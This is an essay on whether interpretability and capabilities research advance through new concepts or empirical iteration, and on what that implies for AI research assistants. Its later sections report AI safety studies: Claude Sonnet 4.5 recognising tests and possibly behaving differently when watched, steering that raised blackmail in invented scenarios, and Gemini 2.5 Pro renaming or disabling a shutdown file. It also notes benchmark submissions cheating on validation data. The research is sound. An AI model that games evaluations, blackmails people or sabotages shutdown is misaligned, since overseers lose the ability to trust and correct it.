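# Conceptual Breakthroughs and Empirical Iteration in Interpretability and AI Capabilities Research

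## What counts as a concept, an iteration and research taste

To build a modern AI model, engineers set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then changes those weights until the network does well at its task, which for a language model is mostly predicting the next piece of text. The trained network often works very well, but nobody programmed it line by line or wrote down how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by studying its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it handles a particular input. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the actual computations that produce the behaviour. Capabilities research aims to make AI models perform better or cost less to train and run.

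AI systems now do part of the work in both fields. They write code, launch experiments and draft reports, and people who worry about the safety of advanced AI have asked which field this help will speed up more. If capabilities research gains much more, models will grow stronger faster than anyone comes to understand them. A common argument says to expect just that:

1. Missing concepts limit progress in interpretability.
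2. Progress in capabilities comes mainly from scaling (larger models, more data, more computation) and from small changes that researchers test one by one.
3. AI assistants do this kind of repeated testing better than they do conceptual work.
4. So AI assistants favour capabilities research over interpretability.

Any of the premises could be false, and the conclusion doesn't follow from them as directly as it seems to. For example, quick, easy tests might uncover the missing concepts. "Conceptual" may also mean different things in the claim about interpretability and the claim about AI assistants. Checking this requires definitions and a rough idea of what researchers in these fields do day to day.

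### A working week in each field

Take one of the humbler questions in capabilities research. During training, each step moves the weights a little, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. Most training runs vary it on a schedule, say a short rise and then a long decline. A researcher suspects that it would be better to hold the rate high for longer and drop it steeply at the end. She trains two copies of a small model that differ only in the schedule, and compares their validation loss, a measure of how badly each model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the new schedule wins, she repeats the run with different random starting points and then on a larger model, because an effect at small size can vanish at a bigger one. By Friday she has an answer. A colleague who never heard her reasons for trying the schedule can read the same answer off the same curve.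 (Researchers often convert such a win into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance.)

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that follows nearly this routine. A "Researcher", who may be a language model or a human expert, describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent implements it on a single graphics processor and reports back. The Researcher reads the validation score and designs the next experiment, repeating the process until either 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time have been used. The final result comes from separate test data whose scores the Researcher never sees. This helps make the result trustworthy, because a third of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn rejected for cheating had trained on the validation data.

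Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to know what a direction in a model's activations represents. The activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, which she can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular weighted mix of the numbers. She runs the model over a large body of text, reads the passages where the activations point most strongly along the direction, and finds that most are legal contracts. The direction might represent contracts, formal English, obligation, or just the word "shall". She writes new passages to separate these possibilities, such as a contract in slang and a recipe full of "shall". Then she adds the direction to the activations while the model writes about something else, and the text comes out stiff and formal but only occasionally includes a contract.

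By Friday she has a hypothesis that she half believes. A colleague may object that she is studying the wrong thing, because her direction could be a blend of several features. On the superposition hypothesis, a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. She can report how well her label predicts where the direction is active, but researchers disagree about whether a high score amounts to understanding.

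### Telling a breakthrough from an iteration

Empirical iteration is repeated trial and measurement that improves a result while the question and the measure stay fixed. The learning-rate schedule is an example, since it improved a score on an existing measure. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that changes a field's units of analysis, its questions or its measure of success. The argument that researchers should interpret directions rather than single neurons changed the unit, and people then asked different questions about the same network.

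This test classifies work by kind, regardless of size or difficulty. Some iterations take years and great ingenuity, and many new concepts turn out to be useless. The test also doesn't sort every case cleanly. A group of mostly Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. It beat earlier systems on translation scores the field already used, as an iteration does, so nobody had to adopt a new standard of success to see that it was good. But it also changed the components researchers went on to build with, which makes it a conceptual breakthrough by the definition above.

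### Having an idea and knowing that it is good

Philosophers of science have long separated having an idea from testing it. In 1840, William Whewell divided discovery into a "happy thought", the working out of that thought until it binds a set of facts together, and its verification. He held that no rule could produce the happy thought, though only a prepared mind would have it. He believed one could give guidance for the other two steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* recounts how the separation became sharper in the twentieth century, as a distinction between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification", terms that philosophers usually associate with Hans Reichenbach. Philosophers were to study whether the evidence supported an idea and leave the question of how someone came by it to psychology.

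The aspect of recognition that matters for the argument about AI assistants is feedback quality, meaning how quickly and reliably, and with how few resources, a researcher can tell whether a piece of work succeeded. When feedback quality is high, a field can recognise a large idea without agreeing on any theory. Validation loss, for example, is the same whether a researcher thinks a new architecture imitates human memory or merely suits the hardware. If the architecture lowers the loss, rivals will quickly adopt it, even if its inventor reached it by analogy, by luck or from a false theory. The contracts example has no such measure yet. Whether the direction "represents obligation" depends partly on what one thinks representing is, so two people with different views on that can look at the same experiments and both remain unpersuaded.

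Judging ideas without such feedback is hard, even for experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned research ideas about language models to 43 researchers, who each spent about a hundred hours carrying one out. Some ideas came from human experts and others from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from 2024. Before execution, expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an overall score of 5.4 on a ten-point scale and the human ideas 4.6. After execution, reviewers who did not know where an idea came from gave the AI ideas 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The larger drop for AI ideas is statistically robust, but their lower final score is not if each idea is counted once. The experts' initial judgement was also a poor guide to the results, since in most cases scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores after it.

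*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a later project, tries to train this sort of recognition into a model. It starts from the observation that an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail in practice. It fine-tunes fairly small language models on pairs of competing ideas, labeled by which did better on a named benchmark, so that a model can pick the likely winner before anyone tests either. It is hard to see how anyone would build such a dataset for rival accounts of what a direction in a network represents, because there is no agreed record of which account won.

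### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing, before the results are in, which questions, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing. Researchers have started to measure it in AI systems, though they do not all measure the same thing.

Jaffe and Sherburn use "research taste" to mean picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but their benchmark fixes the problem and tests only the design and interpretation. They measure taste by the processor time needed to reach a given score, so a model that matches an expert's score in half the time has twice the expert's taste. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had 2.3 times the baseline taste, with a wide confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn point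 out that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify with quick feedback.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, leaves more of the choice to the agent. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper, forecast the outcomes and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Each model did the exercise both as a single researcher and as a team made up of copies of itself. Another agent then attempted every experiment, including the ones at the bottom of the ranking. Of 415 proposals, a panel of AI judges found 194 sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. So the agents produced worthwhile experiments in quantity. Choosing among them went less well. An agent's top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence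 that it beat simply taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first. (The auditors were language models too, so one should not lean too hard on their notion of value.)

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives the broadest definition of taste, covering what to read, which problems to take up and which methods to try. It judges agents against what human researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, agents built on six language models fell well short of this standard, and letting many more agents contribute did not close the gap. But what a community publishes next reflects fashion as well as merit, and an agent with better taste than the community would also score badly.

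Whether AI systems have research taste therefore depends a good deal on the definition, and their results are best where someone else has already chosen the question and how to score the answer. Current practice in AI laboratories seems consistent with this. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas or decide budgets.

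### Kuhn's stages

People who ask whether a field has found its concepts yet usually borrow their terms from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A young science is preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed concepts, methods or standards of success, and rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. Then one school solves some of the shared problems so impressively that the others join it, and its solution becomes the paradigm, a model for later work. During the normal science that follows, researchers use familiar methods to solve puzzles that they have good reason to think solvable, and the solutions build up. Researchers ignore or explain away anomalies, the puzzles they can't solve, for as long as they can, but when enough serious ones accumulate, they lose confidence and the field is in crisis. If a rival framework then replaces the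 old one, that is a scientific revolution, or paradigm shift. It improves the field's overall ability to solve puzzles, though some earlier explanations may be lost.

Kuhn's account of what a paradigm does for the people who share it is the part most relevant to the argument about AI assistants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and researchers also use it to judge proposed solutions. A preparadigmatic field would then lack both good ideas and the means of recognising them. Kuhn rejected the separation between discovery and justification, but one can accept much of what he says about standards and still find the separation useful for practical questions, such as whether two researchers who disagree about everything else could settle a particular claim by running an experiment.

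Many interpretability researchers call their field preparadigmatic, though not everyone accepts the label. Capabilities research fits Kuhn's scheme awkwardly because it has exemplars that everyone copies and scores that everyone reports, as a mature science does, but rather little agreed theory of why its methods work. It seems to have relied for years mostly on a shared standard of success, whereas in Kuhn's account the theory and the standard tend to arrive together in one admired solution.

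### Carlsmith's three grades of research

In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by how easily people can evaluate it. Alignment here means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Carlsmith focuses on evaluation because automating research depends on it. If developers can score a kind of work, they can train an AI system on the score, or adjust the system in other ways until its work is good. If they cannot tell good work from bad, the system may game their tests or produce output they do not know how to interpret.

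Carlsmith ranks research by how hard it is to evaluate. The easiest is "number go up" work, which has a crisp quantitative metric such as a language model's prediction loss. Normal empirical science is harder because reviewers have to judge whether an experiment was well conducted, how to read the results and what to try next. But they can rely on further experiments, and sometimes on mathematics, and their record over the centuries is fairly strong. Conceptual research is the hardest. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people think and argue about a claim but never get to look up the answer. Disagreements in these subjects persist, which he takes as a sign that human judgement is weak there.

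He thinks, as someone outside the field, that capabilities research also needs creativity, taste, hypotheses and decisions about which experiments to run first, as other empirical sciences do, so he does not class all of it as easy. He is also not certain that conceptual work will be the hardest for AI systems to take over, because it does not have to wait for experiments and he already finds current models decent at philosophy.

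"Conceptual" in Carlsmith's sense describes how people must judge work at the time they need to judge it, not how new the idea is. General relativity changed the basic concepts of physics, but it was not conceptual in this sense because astronomers could check it against the orbit of Mercury. How conceptual work is can also change over time. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI began as pure argument and became testable once models were capable enough to experiment on.

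The argument for expecting AI assistants to favour capabilities is currently weakest here. It combines the claim that interpretability lacks concepts, which is about ideas nobody has had yet, with the claim that AI assistants are bad at conceptual work, which draws much of its plausibility from work nobody can check. To connect the two, someone has to show that new interpretability concepts would be hard to check, which may be true of only some of them. The contracts researcher could not say for certain what her direction represents, but she could have tested whether her account of it let her predict or change the model's behaviour better than a rival account did. Carlsmith himself includes interpretability, such as tracing a model's internal circuits, in the empirical work he hopes to automate in bulk. If he is right to classify it that way, the case against AI assistants in interpretability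 has to rest on how they handle experiments and interpret results, and their record in philosophy is little evidence of that.

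## The view that interpretability is waiting for new concepts

The people who say that interpretability lacks its basic concepts are mostly interpretability researchers, and their best evidence is that they do not agree on what a "feature" is. They say that a model has a feature for legal contracts or for the Golden Gate Bridge, and they build tools to find such features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with nearly thirty authors from AI companies, non-profits and universities, lists the question of what a feature is among the field's most significant open questions. It notes that the word has several meanings, which is why many people say "latent" for an item found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary.

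The lack of a definition of "feature" gets in the way of experiments. According to the review, researchers reverse engineer a network by breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Suppose the researcher with the contracts direction tests her label and it predicts the direction's activity badly. The label may be wrong, or the direction may never have been a proper part of the network, in which case no label would have worked and she should divide the network differently. A definition of "feature" would help her tell these cases apart. Without one, she could spend months improving the label for a direction that isn't a proper part of the network.

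Interpretability lacks a clear definition of when a feature is present. Lee Sharkey (2025) raises the problem in a footnote to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a blog post based on a talk at Google DeepMind. If a simple weighted sum of a layer's activations reveals whether the text is a contract, most researchers would say that the layer contains that feature. But counting a feature as present when only a complicated nonlinear formula reveals it could make the notion meaningless, because a complicated enough formula can recover a great deal about the input that the model never uses. Sharkey now believes that many of the field's other conceptual problems follow from the missing definition.

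The uncertainty extends to superposition, the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether superposition is true or just useful to assume. If it is only useful, there may be better ways to divide a network. They want firmer foundations and discuss some candidates, including formal theories of causation and mathematical theories of why trained networks do well on inputs they have not seen. None of these has yet given researchers an agreed set of parts to look for.

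### What conceptual work would change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) try to show how better concepts would help researchers in practice. They trace part of the confusion over features to a failure to draw a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely make. A representation has a vehicle, which is the internal thing that carries the information, and a content, which is what the information is about. Researchers use "feature" for the vehicle when they call a direction in the activations a feature, and for the content when they say that being a contract is a feature of the text.

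The two senses raise different research questions. One is which contents a model represents, for instance whether it represents facts about its user. The other is what form the vehicles take, such as whether they are single neurons or directions, and how a model combines vehicles for objects and properties into a vehicle for a whole fact. Someone who confuses the two senses may take evidence about one question as an answer to the other.

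Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that each network has one correct set of parts. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Many researchers treat this as a fault in the method, but it is clearly a fault only if there is one correct set to find. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, choosing a level according to what they want to explain, without having to decide which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should similarly judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose. If they are right, researchers waiting for a definition of "feature" are partly waiting for something that does not exist.

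People who hold this view can point to cases where conceptual criticism changed what experimenters did. By 2023, two groups had used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell whether the model was processing a true or a false sentence. One group described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised poorly. They also argued that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if the model uses it to produce appropriate behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the generalisation failures, and intervened on the activations to check that the directions they had found affected the model's output.

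Something similar happened with introspection. Early experiments measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate, but a model could report accurately by using what it had learned about language models in general. The philosopher Robert Long pointed this out and proposed controls. He and several interpretability researchers then settled on a stricter test, under which a model has privileged access to itself if it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald later distinguished a model's ability to detect that someone has tampered with its activations from direct access to what was inserted. They think a well-known Anthropic experiment shows only the first.

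Williams and colleagues chose these cases to make their point, and they do not count the conceptual criticisms that led nowhere. Still, the cases are good evidence that a missing distinction can waste experiments. They give less support to treating insight and experiment as opposed, because each new distinction suggested a test, and the rest was ordinary experimental work. Williams and colleagues rely on this connection themselves when they answer the complaint that armchair theorising achieves nothing. They reply that some of the philosophers they cite replicate interpretability studies and turn concepts into tests.

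### Discoveries that nobody could have justified in advance

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, draws a different argument for pursuing concepts from the history of science. He was responding to Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind, who announced in late 2025 that they no longer aimed at complete reverse engineering. They would choose projects by how much these were likely to help make advanced AI safe, and check their progress on concrete tasks. Ngo commented that such reasoning steers people away from important scientific work. He argued that the benefits of the biggest breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories. Ngo asks readers to imagine the two considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

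In the exchange that followed, Ngo distinguished science-type from engineering-type approaches to making AI safe. A science-type approach could teach people something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, they will know in advance that it will. He put ambitious interpretability in this group, and called mechanistic interpretability one of only two parts of AI safety research that seem robustly good to him. Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from engineering-type approaches, which in their usage included a great deal of academic science.

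Newton and Darwin are good evidence that nobody can foresee what a theory will be useful for, but people could still test whether their theories were right. Newton's mechanics gave predictions about planets and comets, and Darwin spent about twenty years gathering evidence before he published. Both examples are also successes. Newton spent years on alchemy with much the same curiosity, and little came of it. So Ngo has a case against choosing projects by forecasting their benefits, but we can learn little from it about how much experiment the best projects require.

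David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replies to Nanda with the history of the telescope. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles. Bau, who relies on spectacles himself, compares them to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own, and improved the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then, with no such practical purpose, he pointed the telescope at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks interpretability researchers are at a similar moment, because AI gives them a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart. He wants them to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even with no practical reason to.

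In Bau's first account, Galileo was just curious. A reader named Davi objected that Galileo had long been wrestling with the deepest questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, adding that Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth goes around the Sun, and that Galileo already found the idea compelling, though most philosophers dismissed it as a calculating trick. Another reader, Dan, suggested that people become curious about a question once they see a chance of answering it definitively, and that the telescope gave Galileo that chance.

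After these corrections, Galileo is hard to use as an example of someone waiting for a concept. Copernicus had already supplied the concept, and Galileo needed an instrument to observe with. The argument about AI assistants depends heavily on whether interpretability is like astronomy before Copernicus or astronomy before the telescope, because building and testing instruments is much closer to the work these assistants already do.

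### Whether the field is preparadigmatic

Sharkey denies that interpretability was ever preparadigmatic in Kuhn's sense, because he thinks researchers have had borrowed concepts all along. In his view, the field inherited almost everything from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. People in those fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many units, and that representations can overlap.

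Researchers also inherited methods from neuroscience. They collect the inputs that most strongly activate a unit, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in 1959, and they switch off components, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning parts of a brain. The results that people admire are similar too. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021, interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

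Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, simply showing that networks contained interpretable structure counted as a contribution. This wave ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the second, from 2022, researchers turned from neurons to directions and sparse autoencoders. By June 2025, Sharkey thought this wave was in crisis, with a list of problems it could not solve, starting with how to define a feature. He says the field needs new theories, concepts, methods and experiments to get out of the crisis. He tentatively suggests that some of these may come from his team's work on splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. Under that approach, a feature would be whatever property of the input triggers a particular mechanism.

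He grants that whether interpretability is preparadigmatic depends on which field it is considered part of. He says the label could validly apply to interpretability as a branch of machine learning, because its researchers have had to fight for recognition there and are still establishing an agreed set of facts and practices.

A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted Sharkey's account of where the field's ideas came from. The commenter argued that the shared ideas date from decades when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped more, and that turning something up or down to see what happens is the most basic kind of experiment in nearly every science. Another commenter, TsviBT, was willing to accept Sharkey's history but asked what word people should use instead to say that the field still has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter.

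A third commenter suggested simply saying that the field lacks good paradigms, and had already argued this in an essay assessing the candidates. The commenter praised a mathematical analysis of the transformer that Anthropic researchers published in 2021, but found it too low-level, like a complete account of an animal's chemistry for someone who wants to know whether the animal has goals. The commenter was more critical of the idea that models represent concepts as directions. When researchers fail to find a direction for a concept, the data may have been poor, the model may be unusual, or the model may represent the concept in some other way or not use it at all. Because a failure can be explained in so many ways, the idea predicts little in advance. TsviBT still wanted a single word for fields in this condition, arguing that they have a lot in common and that this affects how people should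 do research and build up the field.

Adam Shai, an interpretability researcher, asked how any of this should change what the median researcher does. He guessed that many people who say "preparadigmatic" mean only that the field currently has no good paradigm. Sharkey replied that he was not sure the question was very relevant to action.

Whether the field counts as having a paradigm matters less than the length of the argument suggests, because both sides conclude that it needs new concepts. Sharkey says this is because its paradigm is failing, while his critics say it has no real paradigm. Sharkey and Shai disagree more substantially about how far away the new concepts are. Shai thinks researchers don't have the right framework. Sharkey expects that current ideas are closer to it than Shai believes, and sees no reason to prefer searching far from those ideas to searching near them.

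### From missing concepts to insight over experiments

Even if interpretability does need new concepts, the argument about AI assistants also requires that finding them depend more on insight than on experiments. Shai offers some direct evidence that it does. Neuroscientists can blame their slow progress on the difficulty of experimenting on brains, but interpretability researchers have had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on for several years. If the inherited ideas have not taken them very far, he suggests, the ideas are probably at fault. Another commenter cites Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who in 2017 tried neuroscientists' standard methods on a microprocessor. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, yet disabling its parts and watching what failed did not reveal how it was organised.

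Shai rightly calls his own evidence weak. A few disappointing years may mean that the ideas are wrong, that people chose the experiments badly, or that the problem is hard. The microprocessor example is stronger evidence that unlimited measurement does not help much if one has the wrong idea of what to measure, but it does not show where the right idea would come from.

One objection to the inference is that a field can make a lot of progress without agreeing on its central concept. Alfred Sturtevant drew the first map of genes on a chromosome in 1913, forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and biologists still use "gene" in several senses. Sharkey and colleagues concede that confused concepts can be useful in interpretability too. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples of practical gains. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way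 of attributing a network's decisions to find a record-setting image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, later led to better versions of a rival to the transformer.

The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that usefulness is not the same as understanding, and that researchers should be honest about which they are scoring. That objection would apply here. These examples also offer little comfort to someone who hopes that understanding will keep up with performance, because both made models perform better and so count, by the usual definitions, as gains for capabilities research.

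The inference also assumes that new concepts come from somewhere other than experiments, but Sharkey's account of the field's history is evidence against this. Researchers found that single neurons respond to unrelated things by examining neurons, which made them ask what the real units were. Superposition was a possible answer, and by Sharkey's account the idea goes back to perhaps 1997 in neuroscience. The dictionary method that people later used to act on it had appeared there a year earlier. Yet interpretability researchers made little visible progress on the problem for several years, until a group at Anthropic studied superposition closely in small artificial networks in 2022. Someone had to notice that the existing idea applied, and then demonstrate it in a system simple enough to check. An AI assistant that had read the neuroscience literature might have helped researchers notice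 the connection, although Sharkey doubts that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field a huge amount of time.

Researchers can also often use experiments to tell whether a new concept is any good, at least if the concept is a new unit. They can test any successor against Sharkey's list of unsolved problems. Sharkey says that his own candidate resolves these problems only in theory, and that finding out whether it does so in practice will take experiments and more robust and scalable methods. Most of this work is iteration once somebody has proposed the idea.

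Experiments help much less when researchers disagree about the standard for judging results. Sharkey and colleagues report that the field has no settled view on which goals to pursue or how to judge success. One researcher may want the network's one true set of parts, while another will accept any division that supports good predictions. More experiments won't settle that disagreement unless the researchers first agree on something that a person who understood the network should be able to do.

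## The view that interpretability advances by testing against concrete tasks

Before studying a network, researchers could decide what someone who understood it should be able to do. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind recommend roughly this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They think interpretability researchers fool themselves very easily, and that a concrete task with an objective result is the best protection. If they are right, the field has lacked feedback more than ideas, and researchers can get more feedback without waiting for a conceptual breakthrough.

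### Goals, proxy tasks and deadlines

A project starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which the team calls a North Star. Such goals usually concern future models, so researchers can't test them directly and instead pick a proxy task they can measure on today's models. For example, if the goal is to uncover the hidden aims of a powerful future system, a proxy could be to train a current model to pursue a secret aim and see whether researchers who don't know the aim can find it. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

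Next they try the easiest methods that might work. They change the prompt, read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, train a probe, or steer the model by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. They design something new only when these fail. The team learned this after spending months improving sparse autoencoders on measures that it now thinks were not very informative.

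One project the team supervised comes close to pure empirical iteration. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked with data in which every example contained such a cue, and tried to keep the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed. The one that worked removes the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations. The datasets changed along the way, but the goal stayed the same, and anyone could see whether a method worked.

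The team also supports exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity and look for a task only afterwards. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model word by word with the ordinary model it came from, and found that the two differed mainly at the starts of certain sentences. Many of these began with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The ordinary model backtracked fairly well if it continued from "Wait", so perhaps it could already backtrack and only had to learn when. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers while the reasoning model occasionally triggered backtracking. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody had this test in mind at the start, but it is fairly demanding,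 because the hybrid would probably have done no better than the ordinary model if the researchers had been wrong about what the training added.

Researchers limit open-ended exploration by setting a deadline in advance, ideally about two weeks. They then look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. It is enough to predict that an intervention will have some effect, but they prefer predictions about the model's behaviour. For example, they consider it better evidence if a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail than if a dictionary item merely appears to represent tests. If they can't find a task, they can extend the deadline once or try something else.

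### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its awareness of tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic puts its models through invented scenarios that give them a chance to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone. By Google DeepMind's account, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, so the score might only have shown how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of the tests explained part of its low rate of deception.

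Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress the model's representation of being in a test. Nanda explained the very simple method in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It uses two prompts, one saying that the model is in a test and the other that it is talking to a real user. Subtracting the activations for the second prompt from those for the first gives a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test". When Lindsey's team subtracted such a direction from the activations during the scenarios, the model misbehaved in about 8% of them. The team did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the pair of prompts, although Nanda's team would have expected them to make this sort of task easier.

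Other accounts report mixed results. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic steered with both sparse autoencoder features and contrasting prompts, and that misaligned responses increased only sometimes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also mentions an increase in some cases. The 8% therefore can't be assumed to hold for steering in general.

A rise in misbehaviour also has two possible explanations. The model may have stopped suspecting a test and behaved as it otherwise would, or the direction may have also carried something about misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the blackmail. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility in a footnote and doubts that it happened here, but regards ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of the task. The proxy task yields a number quickly, but researchers still have to consider what else could have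 changed it. They could check, for instance, whether the same subtraction makes the model misbehave in ordinary conversations, where it had no test to suspect.

The real goal was to handle future models. Anthropic reports that its later Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. A model like this would be good for checking whether a vector from two prompts still works.

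### Tasks as a final check

Nanda's team presents this case as an illustration of its principles, but Lindsey's team did not work the way Nanda's recommends. The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, it blackmailed more, and they could tell the result was worth pursuing. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he usually takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything on it until he works out what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

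In the test-awareness project, optimising for a target could have done harm. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might well have found one, and the misbehaviour rate would have become meaningless. They could safely have optimised for suppressing awareness, but this did not narrow things down enough, because several vectors entirely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. They had to keep experimenting to get a sense of what was happening.

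Another project in Lindsey's group, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what the "Assistant" is, the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a definite goal before noticing that the direction accounting for most of the variation in their data seemed to correspond to this character. They had tasks to try only after that, such as testing whether holding the model towards the Assistant end of this direction makes it harder to trick into breaking its rules. Google DeepMind grants that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning.

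Nanda's team thinks Lindsey can work this way because his group has excellent research taste and can study the internals of new models before almost anyone else, which leaves it plenty to discover. The team doubts that this applies to many of its readers. It also says that exploratory work generally requires more taste than work on a fixed task, and that the largest discoveries might come disproportionately from basic science. Members disagree about how much weight to give that possibility. But they expect too many researchers already choose basic science because they enjoy it, so they would like the next researcher to be more pragmatic.

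The 2022 study that got interpretability researchers working on superposition counts against their rules, because it used small artificial networks. They leave toy models and very small language models off their list of good places to explore, since oddities found there may not carry over to large models, and they hold projects on them to a higher standard. The study might have met that standard, but it is hard to say what proxy task on a large model the researchers could have named at the time.

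If Lindsey is right about where tasks help, AI assistants would be most useful later in a project. Once the task is fixed, an agent can try one method after another, as agents do in *TasteVal*. Deciding which odd result deserves another month of work is closer to ranking experiments, and Kanke's agents were worse at ranking experiments than at proposing them.

### Why models resisted shutdown

The team's other main example did not involve the model's internals. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had reported that some models sabotage a mechanism for shutting them down. One possible explanation is that these models value their own survival. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes an investigation of a similar set-up. The model solves maths problems on a simulated computer, runs a command to fetch each one, and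 must submit all its answers at the end. The third time it runs the command, it also receives a notice that running it again will shut the machine down. If the model allows the shutdown, it cannot submit its answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the command immediately in only 7% of 1,000 attempts. This is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers counted everything else as non-compliance, including attempts to save its work or submit early. When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. In some of the remaining attempts, the model tried to rename the shutdown file or remove the file's permission to run.

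The researchers then read the model's reasoning. Whenever it failed to comply after the warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task, or at least avoid losing its progress. Perhaps it could not tell which instruction took priority, so they rewrote the prompt to put shutdown above everything else. They also specified that complying meant running the command again, because the model sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. It then complied in all 1,000 attempts. It complied even when they told it that they would wipe it and a newer model would replace it, which should provoke a survival drive if anything would. When they restored the original instructions and asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, it again complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the rewritten prompts.

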